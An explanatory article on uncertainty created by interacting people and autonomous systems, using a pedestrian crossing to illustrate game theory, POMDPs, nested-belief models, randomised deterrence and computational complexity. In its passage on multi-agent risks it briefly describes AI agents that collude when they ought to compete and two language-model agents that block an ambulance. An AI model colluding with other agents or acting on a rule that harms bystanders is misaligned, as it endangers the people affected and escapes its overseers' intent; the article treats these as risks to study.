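# Uncertainty from many interacting human and artificial actors

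## Why other actors are harder to predict than nature

Autonomous systems such as driverless cars, trading programs and software assistants work among people and other machines that react to them. Engineers have good methods for handling uncertainty from nature, such as noise in a camera or ice on a road. People and other machines are harder to predict because what they do depends partly on what they expect the system to do. Control engineers, economists, software engineers and AI researchers each have their own names for this problem.

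An automated car approaching a crossing without traffic lights shows most of the difficulty. Two pedestrians stand at the kerb, a human driver comes the other way, and a second automated car, from another company, waits in the side street. All five road users are *actors*: people, organisations or machines whose choices affect the outcome. The automated cars are also *AI agents*, AI systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps. (Most AI agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text, but a car need not.)

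Each actor follows a *policy*, a rule that picks its next action from what it has observed. The first car's policy might be to slow down whenever someone stands within a metre of the kerb. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one actor, and it can combine time saved with the risk of injury. An actor's *type* is a hidden trait that shapes its policy. For example, the car cannot detect that one pedestrian is late and bold while the other is nervous.

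An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each actor, in which no actor can gain by changing only its own policy. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) has a small example with a cyclist and an automated car. The cyclist's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist yields | 18, 10 | 15, 4 |
| Cyclist walks across | −500, −400 | 0, 5 |

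With these payoffs, the cyclist does better by yielding, whatever the car does. If the cyclist yields, the car gets 10 by going and 4 by stopping, so the only equilibrium is "cyclist yields, car goes". But this prediction depends on the payoffs being accurate. If the cyclist valued walking across in front of a stopped car at 20 instead of 0, "cyclist walks across, car stops" would also be an equilibrium, and neither could predict the other's choice from the payoffs alone, even if they knew all of them.

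### Chance, lack of knowledge and strategic uncertainty

Some of what the car cannot predict is due to chance, such as a gust that blows a hat into the road. Some is due to lack of knowledge, as when the car's software predicts children on scooters badly because it was trained on few examples of them. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task, and epistemic uncertainty as a gap in the model's knowledge that more data or computation can in principle close. A standard way to measure the two is to train many models and compare the probability each assigns to a pedestrian stepping out. If every model assigns 50 per cent, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half assign 0 and half assign 100, the average is still 50 per cent, but all the uncertainty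 is epistemic, because it comes from disagreement between the models that more data should settle.

*Strategic uncertainty* is not knowing what others will do when their choice depends on what they expect you and others to do. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, point out that it is endogenous, meaning that an actor who changes its own behaviour also changes the uncertainty it faces. Better brakes on a car don't affect a storm, but they may well change how pedestrians behave around the car. In an experiment reported in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), a safety precaution produced some of the behaviour it was meant to guard against. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle, with a safety operator on board who could cut the power. The operator had to do so three times.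 The subjects involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have behaved less aggressively without one.

Many studies still treat people's behavior as random, which is reasonable for some purposes. In *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017), simulated pedestrians arrive by a Poisson process, the usual model for independent random arrivals, then look at the oncoming vehicle and choose a walking speed. One cautious driving strategy was more efficient than a model of human drivers from Ann Arbor. But because the experimenters set the flow of pedestrians, the simulation cannot show whether more people would step out once they knew how such cars drive.

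More data may not help with that question. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when acting on a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Their simplest example is a biased coin, and it carries over to the kerb. Let *x* be +1 for a pedestrian at the kerb's edge and −1 for one standing back, and let the chance of stepping out be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x.$$

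Here μ is the real link between where people stand and what they do, θ is the link the car's model currently assumes, and ε is how strongly pedestrians respond to a car that drives on that assumption. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. With no model in use, θ is 0 and 70 per cent of the people at the edge step out. The model is trained on this figure, and the car starts to slow for them. They see it slow, and 74 per cent now step out. After retraining, the model predicts 74 per cent, but 74.8 per cent step out. With further retraining, both figures settle at 75. A million extra observations before the first deployment would have made the estimate of 70 per cent more precise, but no closer to 75. Retraining also doesn't find the model with the smallest average squared error. That model would predict 83 per cent when 77 per cent step out, because more extreme predictions make the pedestrians' behaviour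 more uniform and so easier to predict.

In this example, retraining at least converges. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges in general if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a curvature that never vanishes) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the practical result as a loop of retraining in which the deployed model is always non-optimal.

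The proof also assumes that the same model always draws the same response. If that held at the crossing, the manufacturer could vary how the car drives and record how people respond to each version. This would turn much of the strategic uncertainty into ordinary lack of knowledge. The assumption fails when pedestrians keep learning about the car or tell their friends about it.

Some work does not give uncertainty about other actors a separate category. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a paper on AI agents that learn together by trial and reward, counts other agents' random choices and shifting policies as chance, and unfamiliarity with how those agents work as lack of knowledge. This classification is probably good enough for deciding how far to trust noisy training data. It is less useful for choosing the car's policy, because the amount of uncertainty then depends on the choice. Rovatsos had already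 argued in *Autonomy versus uncertainty* (2005) that the autonomy of other agents differs substantially from uncertainty as traditionally understood and needs new methods.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, tried to separate the three kinds of uncertainty in the laboratory. They kept the possible payoffs the same and varied only whether the outcome depended on a lottery with known odds, a lottery with unknown odds, or another participant's choice in a game. The median participant neither liked nor disliked depending on another person as such. But people were pessimistic in a game that rewards matching the other player and optimistic in one that rewards doing the opposite. A crossing is closer to the second game, since one side should go when the other waits. If the optimism carries over to the street, each side will tend to expect the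 other to give way.

### Four sources at one crossing

The number of actors matters first because the possible combinations of their choices multiply. A *joint action* is one such combination, with one choice for each actor. If each of *N* actors has *m* possible actions, there are *m*ᴺ joint actions. If the five road users can each go, slow, stop or swerve, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions at every step, and about a billion possible sequences over three steps. With twenty road users, a single step has about 1.1 trillion joint actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates 9,765,625 joint actions for ten agents with five actions each, and concludes that learning a separate value for each joint action is rarely practical.

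These counts overstate the difficulty somewhat, because most combinations make no difference to the car. A pedestrian walking away from the road can do any of four things without affecting the car. But the car must work out which actors it can ignore, and its view gets worse as the street fills. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that with more agents, each one also knows a smaller part of the situation, and its surroundings shift more as the others learn. Messages between machines help only partly, because if the second car reports that the road is clear, the first car inherits any uncertainty in that report, often without knowing where it came from. Large groups also behave differently when their members do the same thing at the same time more often than they would if they chose independently (*correlated behaviour*).

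Even a single pedestrian is hard to predict because people react differently. When an automated car slows, a bold pedestrian walks, while a nervous one waits or starts and turns back. The car has to revise its guess about which type it faces from a second or two of movement. The same person may also react differently to different cars. Adam Millard-Ball, a transport researcher, observes in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians usually yield to cars even where they have right of way, because the driver may be drunk or not looking. The same people can safely cross in front of an automated car, provided it can see them in time to brake. To predict what pedestrians will do, the car therefore has to account for what they believe about it, including whether they have noticed that it is automated.

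A *self-interested* actor pursues the best outcome for itself and is indifferent to the outcome for the system. Millard-Ball's game-theory model, as UC Santa Cruz reported it, suggests that the strategic disadvantage of risk-averse cars will slow them down in urban traffic and may hamper their adoption. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, people learn that a machine always yields, and it stops making progress. Machines can exploit each other in the same way. If one car's software puts its own passenger's time first and predicts that another car will brake, it will pull out, even though nobody involved wants a collision.

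A *malicious* actor gains from the system's failure or from harm to others, and adapts to the system's defences. At the crossing, this could be someone who steps out to trap the car and rob its passenger, or who holds up a false stop sign and redesigns it once the car learns to ignore the old one. A malicious motive changes which remedies work. Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle to usually give way in the end, but always with a small probability of not doing so. This deters a pedestrian who wants to save a few seconds, because a collision is bad for both sides, but gives someone who wants the car to crash no reason to hold back.

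### Where three classifications put the problem

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) classifies uncertainty in software where several language-model agents work together, using a system for reading heart ultrasound as its case study. It separates gaps in our knowledge from indeterminacy in the world, which full information would not remove. It classes the uncertainty created by other actors as a form of indeterminacy, called "interaction uncertainty", alongside chance and changes in the software's own structure while it runs. The paper gives three causes of interaction uncertainty: actions trigger adaptive responses, outcomes depend on agents reacting to each other, and no agent has a view of the whole system. We therefore can't predict the diagnosis a cardiologist and the software will reach together by studying them separately.

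Calling strategic uncertainty irreducible seems too strong. Data about each actor alone may not reduce it, but rules and signals can. A traffic light, for example, removes most of the guesswork at a crossing without supplying any information about the pedestrians' characters, because it changes what people have reason to do and what they can expect of each other.

Work on self-adaptive software, meaning programs that reconfigure themselves while they run, treats uncertainty about other actors as closer to a lack of knowledge. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists fifteen sources of uncertainty, two of them under human aspects. "Human in the loop" covers users and administrators who may not operate the system correctly. "Multiple ownership" covers parts from different owners whose behaviour is partly unknown. The paper classifies multiple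 ownership as mainly a lack of knowledge, with an element of chance because an outside supplier may change a component without telling anyone. The second car's overnight software update would fit under multiple ownership. A passer-by fits the list less well, and the list has no entry for attackers.

Researchers who work on self-adaptive systems seem to give little thought to people as a source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed them and found that 25 defined uncertainty as lack of knowledge and 11 as unpredictable situations. Respondents who thought some sources arise more often than others mentioned the environment 12 times and human interaction twice. Some may have counted people as part of the environment rather than as a separate source.

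*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways interactions between agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Seven risk factors contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

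Their driving example shows that agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Untrained copies failed to make way in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The training more or less guaranteed a clash, so these results don't indicate how often real cars would fail. They do show that two agents can block an ambulance even when each competently follows its own rule for letting it through. This classification clearly covers the attacker and the selfish car, but the nervous pedestrian is harder to place because the subject is advanced AI agents.

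A team that treats the problem as missing knowledge will collect data or ask suppliers for notice of changes, and one that treats it as conflicting goals will look at incentives and rules, but the crossing needs both approaches.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical models can be used to work out what follows from given payoffs and beliefs, but not to establish that real actors have them, and a small error can matter a great deal. Velasevic and colleagues describe a system that grows by 5 per cent a step if left alone, but shrinks by about 2 per cent a step under the combined effort of two players at equilibrium. If that effort falls by a third, the system starts to grow again.

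Experiments with people can establish causes, because the experimenter changes one thing at a time, but it would be unethical to put participants in real danger. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second, and everyone knew about its operator. Fitting their model to the crossings showed that the pedestrians behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth 3 seconds of their time. On a real road, Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds.

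Simulations can include more people than any laboratory experiment and model disasters that no laboratory could stage, but the simulated people follow whatever rules the programmer wrote. Experiments with groups of AI agents partly avoid this weakness because they can test the same systems that companies deploy. The setting is still artificial, though, and results can become outdated quickly as new models replace old ones. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask for studies of how well such tests and simulations match real deployments.

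Records of systems in use show how strangers, including malicious ones, behave when the stakes are real, though they rarely include a comparison case. A log can show that a pedestrian stepped out in front of an automated car, but not whether she would have waited if a human had been driving.

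## Models of actors who reason about each other

### One decision-maker

The standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has six parts: the possible states of the world (*S*), the available actions (*A*), the probability of each next state after each action (*T*), the possible observations (Ω), the probability of each observation in each state (*O*), and a reward for each action in each state (*R*). The decision-maker never sees the state itself. It holds a *belief*, which here means a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action *a* and observation *o*:

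$$b'(s') = \beta \, O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives a prediction of how the world has changed, *O* is the weight for each possible state based on how well it fits the new observation, and β scales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief contains all the useful information from past observations, so solving the model means finding the best action for each belief.

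At the crossing, the hidden state can be a pedestrian's type. Suppose the car's software starts with the probabilities in the second column, and then the pedestrian takes one step forward.

| Type | Before | Chance of stepping forward | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Opportunistic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Testing the car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

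The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives the last column. The calculation doesn't need *T* because a pedestrian's type doesn't change while crossing. The predicted chance of another step forward rises from 30 to 54 per cent. If the pedestrian takes that step, the probability that they are testing the car rises to 50 per cent, and if they stand still, it drops to about 7 per cent.

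A POMDP has no separate place for other actors, so their actions have to go into *T* as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a tiger puzzle to show what this loses. One of two doors hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. After two growls from the same side, a lone player is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth 6.7 on average. In the two-player version, the second player opens a door in one turn out of five, after which the tiger moves to a random side. If the first player treats this as noise, two matching growls give only 95 per cent confidence and an expected value of 4.8. But the doors creak when opened, so a player with an explicit model of the other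 can take a turn without a creak as good evidence that nobody opened a door. This raises confidence to 97 per cent and the expected value to 6.6. A fixed noise term also prevents the first player from ever learning that this particular opponent opens doors more often than most.

### Games with hidden types

The pedestrian's chances of stepping forward were fixed numbers in the table, but an opportunist's chance depends on what she expects the car to do. In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to handle this in game theory, now called Bayesian games. The actors' types are first drawn at random from a distribution they all know. Each actor learns its own type but not the others'. A policy gives an action for each type the actor might have, and in equilibrium every type's action is the best one given the probabilities of the other actors' types.

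The economics blog post *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019) has payoffs that work well as an example, with the pedestrian's payoff listed first.

| | Car goes | Car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian stays | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the car stays with probability *q*, the pedestrian expects 3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) from going and 1 − *q* from staying, so going is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Suppose automated cars always stay, human drivers stay 40 per cent of the time, and the pedestrian can't tell which is which. She should wait as long as fewer than 44 per cent of cars are automated, because the risk that any given car has a human driver is too high. She therefore waits for automated cars too, but she would go if a sign on the roof marked the car as automated. If injury is valued at −5,000 instead of −5, she should wait until about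 99.9 per cent of cars are automated.

Pedestrians' expectations of the car also affect what can be inferred from their behaviour. In a city where everyone expects cars to stop, patient pedestrians might step forward half the time and the other two types 90 per cent of the time. One step forward would then raise the probability of a deliberate test from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the table above.

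Harsanyi's assumption that everyone knows the same distribution of types is hard to defend when one of the actors is a new kind of machine. A tourist who has never seen a driverless car and a resident who passes fifty a day will start from different distributions, and neither knows the other's.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi model the problem from the viewpoint of one actor, who holds beliefs about the others. In their *interactive POMDP*, each state combines a physical state of the world with a model of the other actor. The transitions, observations and rewards now depend on the joint action. A model of the other actor can simply assume that all its actions are equally likely. An "intentional" model describes an actor who has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally. An intentional model of the pedestrian includes her beliefs about the car, which may include what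 she thinks the car's software predicts about her.

Two assumptions keep each actor independent, namely that no other actor can directly see its model or change it. The car can therefore influence what a pedestrian expects only by doing something she can notice, such as braking early.

Updating a belief takes more work than in a POMDP. Suppose the car slows and the pedestrian looks up. For each candidate model of her, the software predicts what she would do and how the street would change as a result, then compares this with what the sensors recorded. It also works out what she could have seen of the car and revises the beliefs she has in that model. She may have been looking at her phone when the car slowed, so the software should also allow for the possibility that her expectations haven't changed.

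Actors can have beliefs about each other's beliefs without end, and no computer can exactly update infinitely many levels of belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the number of levels. A level-0 actor treats everyone else as noise, a level-1 actor has beliefs about level-0 actors, and so on. With *M* candidate models at each level and *l* levels, the full problem requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. An actor at any finite level can still fail to predict one who reasons more deeply. Adding levels doesn't remove this limit, because a perfect predictor would need a model of the other actor's model of the predictor. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting contradiction to the one in the halting problem, which proves that no program can decide for every program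 whether it will ever stop.

They prefer this approach to equilibrium because a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to someone who departs from it. An interactive POMDP always yields an action, the best response to what the actor now predicts. But how good that action is depends on the list of candidate models. If the list has no model of a pedestrian who thinks the car is parked, the software will interpret her behaviour using whichever wrong model fits best, however long it observes her.

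### Models of imperfect reasoning

The models so far assume that actors choose the best action given their beliefs, but people often don't. *Level-k* models keep this assumption but limit how deeply each actor reasons about the others. A level-0 actor follows a naive rule, usually a random choice. A level-1 actor chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 actor chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

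With the blog's payoffs, a level-1 pedestrian expects the car to go half the time and does better by staying, as does a level-1 driver. A level-2 actor expects the other side to stay, so it goes. Two level-1 actors therefore wait for each other, two level-2 actors collide, and two level-3 actors wait again. Knowing that people think only a few steps ahead isn't enough to predict the outcome, because misjudging the number of steps by one reverses the prediction. Changing the level-0 rule can also reverse it. For example, if level-0 cars always stop, a level-1 pedestrian goes.

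*Quantal response* models take the other route and let people make mistakes in choosing. An actor takes action *a* with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff the actor expects from *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ measures how sensitive the actor is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a perfect one. In a quantal response equilibrium, every actor makes mistakes of this kind and correctly expects the others to make them.

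A pedestrian who thinks the car will stay with probability 0.6 values going at −0.2 and staying at 0.4. If she always chose the better option, she would never go, but at λ = 1 she goes 35 per cent of the time. If she puts the probability at 0.8, going is better by 1.2, and she goes 77 per cent of the time. Small changes in belief therefore produce small changes in behaviour, which seems more realistic than a sudden switch at a probability of two-thirds.

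The formula predicts that serious mistakes are very rare, which is a weakness for modelling road users. If injury has a payoff of −5,000, a 1 per cent risk of being hit makes going worse by about 47, and the predicted chance of going at λ = 1 is practically zero. Yet people do step out in front of cars, often because they never looked. Quantal response assumes that people weigh their options, even if badly, so a safety engineer needs a separate type for people who don't.

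Better models of people can also make software more effective. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay on software that works in groups with people, reports that negotiating programs that allowed for altruism and selfishness outperformed those that played equilibrium strategies.

### The freezing robot

A robot can get stuck even among people who don't want to exploit it. According to *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010), this happens once the robot's surroundings become so complex that its planning software rates every way forward as unsafe. Most navigation software at the time predicted each person's path separately and then looked for a safe path around the predictions. The further ahead the software predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, and in a busy corridor those areas soon cover the whole floor.

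According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze in a dense crowd if its software had no model of cooperation, because there may be no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others shift a little to let them pass, and the gap opens only once someone starts to move into it.

The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, writes the joint prediction, up to scaling, as

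$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \psi(f^R, f)\; p(f^R \mid z)\; p(f \mid z).$$

Here *f*ᴿ is the robot's path, *f* is the set of people's paths, and *z* is the measurements so far. The last two factors are the separate predictions. The function ψ is close to zero for paths that collide and close to one for paths that keep apart. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and takes the first step of its own path in that combination.

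Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor, and each is equally likely to pass along the left wall or the right wall. If the robot predicts the person's choice separately from its own, it faces a 50 per cent chance of collision on either side, so it stops. A joint prediction weights each pair of choices by a factor ψ. If ψ is 0.05 when both choose the same wall and 1 otherwise, the predicted chance of collision falls to about 5 per cent, and the robot can move.

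That improvement comes entirely from assuming that the person will cooperate. If she is looking at her phone, the true chance is still 50 per cent. Trautman describes robots that underestimate cooperation as overcautious and robots that overestimate it as overaggressive. On balance the evidence favours joint prediction. He cites an experiment in crowds of 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre, in which robots with separate models did about three times worse on safety than robots with joint ones.

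### The crossing game

Joint prediction helps a car when the people around it are willing to make room, but it helps less when some of them have a reason not to. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses pedestrians and cars as players of *chicken*, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in this model loses to a conventional car but wins against a self-driving one.

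With the blog's payoffs, the game has one equilibrium in which the car goes and the pedestrian stays, and another in which the pedestrian goes and the car stays. (In a third, both choose at random and collide one time in seven.) Traffic lights, zebra crossings and the habit of looking both ways currently settle which equilibrium people play. If the car always yields, the pedestrian gets 3 for going and 0 for staying, and so goes. In most games of chicken, a player gains by visibly committing to go, because the other side then has to give way. The cautious car commits to yielding, so it ends up in the equilibrium that favours the pedestrian.

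*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* also corrects an earlier version of the argument by Jason Thompson and Gemma Read in The Conversation. Under their payoffs, crossing was the pedestrian's best choice even in front of a moving car. With more plausible payoffs, people gain nothing from being reckless. Their advantage comes entirely from being sure that the car will stop, so anything that makes them less sure reduces it.

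Human drivers keep some of that deterrent. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, quotes Millard-Ball as saying that they "retain the credible threat" of hitting a jaywalker, which could give people a reason to keep driving themselves. He also suggests that cities could put up fences, enforce jaywalking laws or excuse automated cars from liability when a pedestrian is at fault. Fences would remove the pedestrian's option of crossing, and fines would make crossing less attractive.

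### Making the car less predictable

The textbook section *Number of Agents* in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* states that acting randomly is often optimal among other reasoning agents, because they can exploit a fixed rule. With the blog's payoffs, a pedestrian gains nothing from stepping out if the car goes one time in three. If injury counts as a loss of 5,000 for her, the car needs to go only about 6 times in 10,000. But the threat works only if the car carries it out. If a tenth of pedestrians step out anyway, a car that goes at this lower rate would hit about 60 people over a million meetings.

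Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle with a model called Sequential Chicken, which spreads the decision over the whole approach. The model divides both paths into boxes. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each move one box (slow) or two (fast), without knowing what the other is about to do. If both reach the crossing point together, each loses a fixed number of seconds. The value of a position depends on the four positions that can follow it:

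$$v_{y,x} = \operatorname{value}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2}\\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2}\end{bmatrix}$$

Here *y* and *x* are the car's and the pedestrian's distances from the crossing point, and "value" means each player's expected payoff at the equilibrium of that single turn. Working backwards from the crossing point gives a probability of yielding at every distance. This probability rises towards one half per turn as the car and pedestrian get closer, so the chance that neither has yielded becomes very small but never reaches zero.

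In the experiment, pedestrians eventually won 57 per cent of the contested situations. Their behaviour fitted the model well between four metres and one metre from the crossing point. Closer than that, they nearly always yielded, whereas the model predicts yielding about half the time. Soni and Fox suggest that some of the deterrent may be discomfort at having a vehicle so close, rather than fear of injury. If so, a slow vehicle could get some pedestrians to yield by coming uncomfortably close more often, with much less risk of hitting anyone. This would probably work better for a delivery robot than for a car at 50 kilometres an hour.

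Osório and Pinto (2019), in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, worked out how much randomness it takes to deter someone who wants to cause harm. A malicious pedestrian jumps in front of a car that has to choose whom to protect. If it protects its passengers, everyone escapes with probability *p*, and otherwise the pedestrian suffers damage *d*. If it protects the pedestrian, everyone escapes with probability *q*, and otherwise the passengers are hurt and the attacker gains *u*. When the attacker knows for certain that the car will protect pedestrians, an attack carries no risk. The attack stops paying if the car protects its passengers with a probability μ of at least

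$$\mu \ge \frac{(1-q)\,u}{(1-q)\,u + (1-p)\,d}.$$

In their example, *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.75, and both *u* and *d* are 1. The right decision is to protect the pedestrian, since that leaves a 25 per cent chance of harm instead of 50. Deterrence requires μ to be at least 0.333. Osório and Pinto add random noise to the car's comparison of the two harms. A moderate amount raises μ to 0.309, which is too low, and twice as much raises it to 0.401, which is enough.

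Noise puts innocent people at risk. Someone who trips into the road in the same situation faced no risk of injury before and now faces a 20 per cent risk. Noise can also encourage attacks. With *p* and *q* exchanged, the car would have protected its passengers without noise, but the larger amount of noise pushes μ below the new threshold of 0.667 and makes an attack worthwhile. The required μ also rises with the attacker's gain. At *u* = 100 in the original example it is 98 per cent, so randomness does little to deter the most determined attackers, who need to be modelled separately.

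A manufacturer could instead keep the decision rule secret, which wouldn't make any decisions worse. Osório and Pinto doubt that it would stay secret, because people can learn the rule by watching what the cars do. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes using the threat of punishment in later encounters to deter human drivers from bullying cautious cars. This avoids random harm to strangers, but a car can only punish someone it meets again and recognises, which is more plausible for commuters on the same road than for pedestrians in a city centre. Fences and signals look better than randomness for dealing with ordinary impatience, because they don't require the car to endanger anyone.

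### How hard the computations are

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that solving an interactive POMDP with a fixed number of levels is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Both results also hold for ordinary POMDPs, so much of the difficulty already arises with one decision-maker and a hidden state.

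Teams face a harder problem. In a *decentralised POMDP*, all members share one reward, but each has to act on its own observations, so its plan has to suit everything the others might have seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan for even two members over a limited number of steps is *NEXP-complete*. This means that, in the worst case, the running time of any method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

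Every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random, but finding one can be hard. In the 2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and then Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng for two players, proved that finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but the known general methods may need an enormous number of steps to reach it. Most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists, though nobody has proved it. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception, and standard software solves them quickly.

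These results are about worst cases, and a particular crossing may be easy. Soni and Fox's software solves its entire game in several seconds when it starts up, then looks up an action every half-second. The results also don't limit how well a car can predict people, because people don't compute equilibria when they decide whether to cross. But they do mean that no single method will handle every situation quickly and exactly. Approximate solutions can be just as hard to find in the worst case, so when an approximation works, it is because the real problem has some helpful structure.

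*Multi-Agent Systems* describes one such structure, "nearly decomposable" settings, in which software needs to reason only about its partners' actions that affect its own. Another is that many paths are nearly the same. By Trautman's formula, sampling joint paths for five people over four planning steps takes on the order of 2⁴⁰ samples, about a trillion. He groups paths into families, such as passing someone on the left or on the right, which reduces the number to about 2⁵, or 32. For nested beliefs, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaced the full set of possibilities at each level with a random sample. This reduced the computation needed to update beliefs, but not the number of policies to compare.

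Approximations from 2025 and 2026 still work mainly by omitting parts of the problem. Soni and Fox's 2026 controller assumes a single pedestrian who walks in a straight line, allows the pedestrian and the vehicle two speeds each, and keeps no record of earlier moves. It therefore treats a pedestrian who has already tested the vehicle ten times the same as a new one, and it can't carry out the belief update described at the start of this section.

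Researchers often train teams of AI agents together, using everyone's observations, then give each agent a policy that needs only its own observations. Many also split the value of a joint action into one part per agent, so ten agents with five actions each need 50 values instead of 9,765,625. The simplest version adds the parts, which works when each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. It fails at a crossing, where going is the best action if the other agent waits and the worst if it also goes.

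## What theory says about large numbers of actors

The share of people in a busy square who will cross in the next minute is often easier to predict than any one person's choice, even though modelling everyone takes far more computation than modelling one person. This is because individual surprises partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends mostly on whether people act independently.

### Averages and correlated behaviour

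Suppose the behaviour of each of *n* actors varies around its expected value with variance *s*², and the correlation between any two actors is *r*. The variance of their total has *n* terms of *s*², one per actor, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each actor paired with each other actor. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{s^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)}{n}$$

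With 1,000 independent actors, the standard deviation of the average is 0.03*s*. If the correlation *r* is 0.3, it is 0.55*s*, and adding more actors barely reduces it because it can never fall below *s*√*r*. The average of the 1,000 is then about as hard to predict as the average of three independent actors. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in any one pair, raises the standard deviation to about 0.1*s*, more than three times the figure for independent actors.

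Rain or a changing traffic light can move a whole crowd at once. Pedestrians also follow each other into the road, and copies of one AI model tend to make similar choices.

Some decisions depend on whether anyone acts, rather than on the average. A car, for example, has to brake if even one person steps into the road. If each of 100 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Correlation usually lowers this figure, because the same number of people step out but on fewer occasions. On those occasions, however, several people are in the road together.

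### Mean-field games

The averaging formula takes people's behaviour as given, but people also respond to the crowd. *Mean-field games*, which two groups of mathematicians introduced independently in the mid-2000s, include this response. They replace the other actors with a distribution, such as the share of passengers in each part of a station at each moment. To solve one, a modeller guesses how the distribution will change, finds the best policy for a single passenger given that guess, and calculates the distribution that would result if everyone followed this policy. If the result matches the guess, the policy is an equilibrium. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the crowd.

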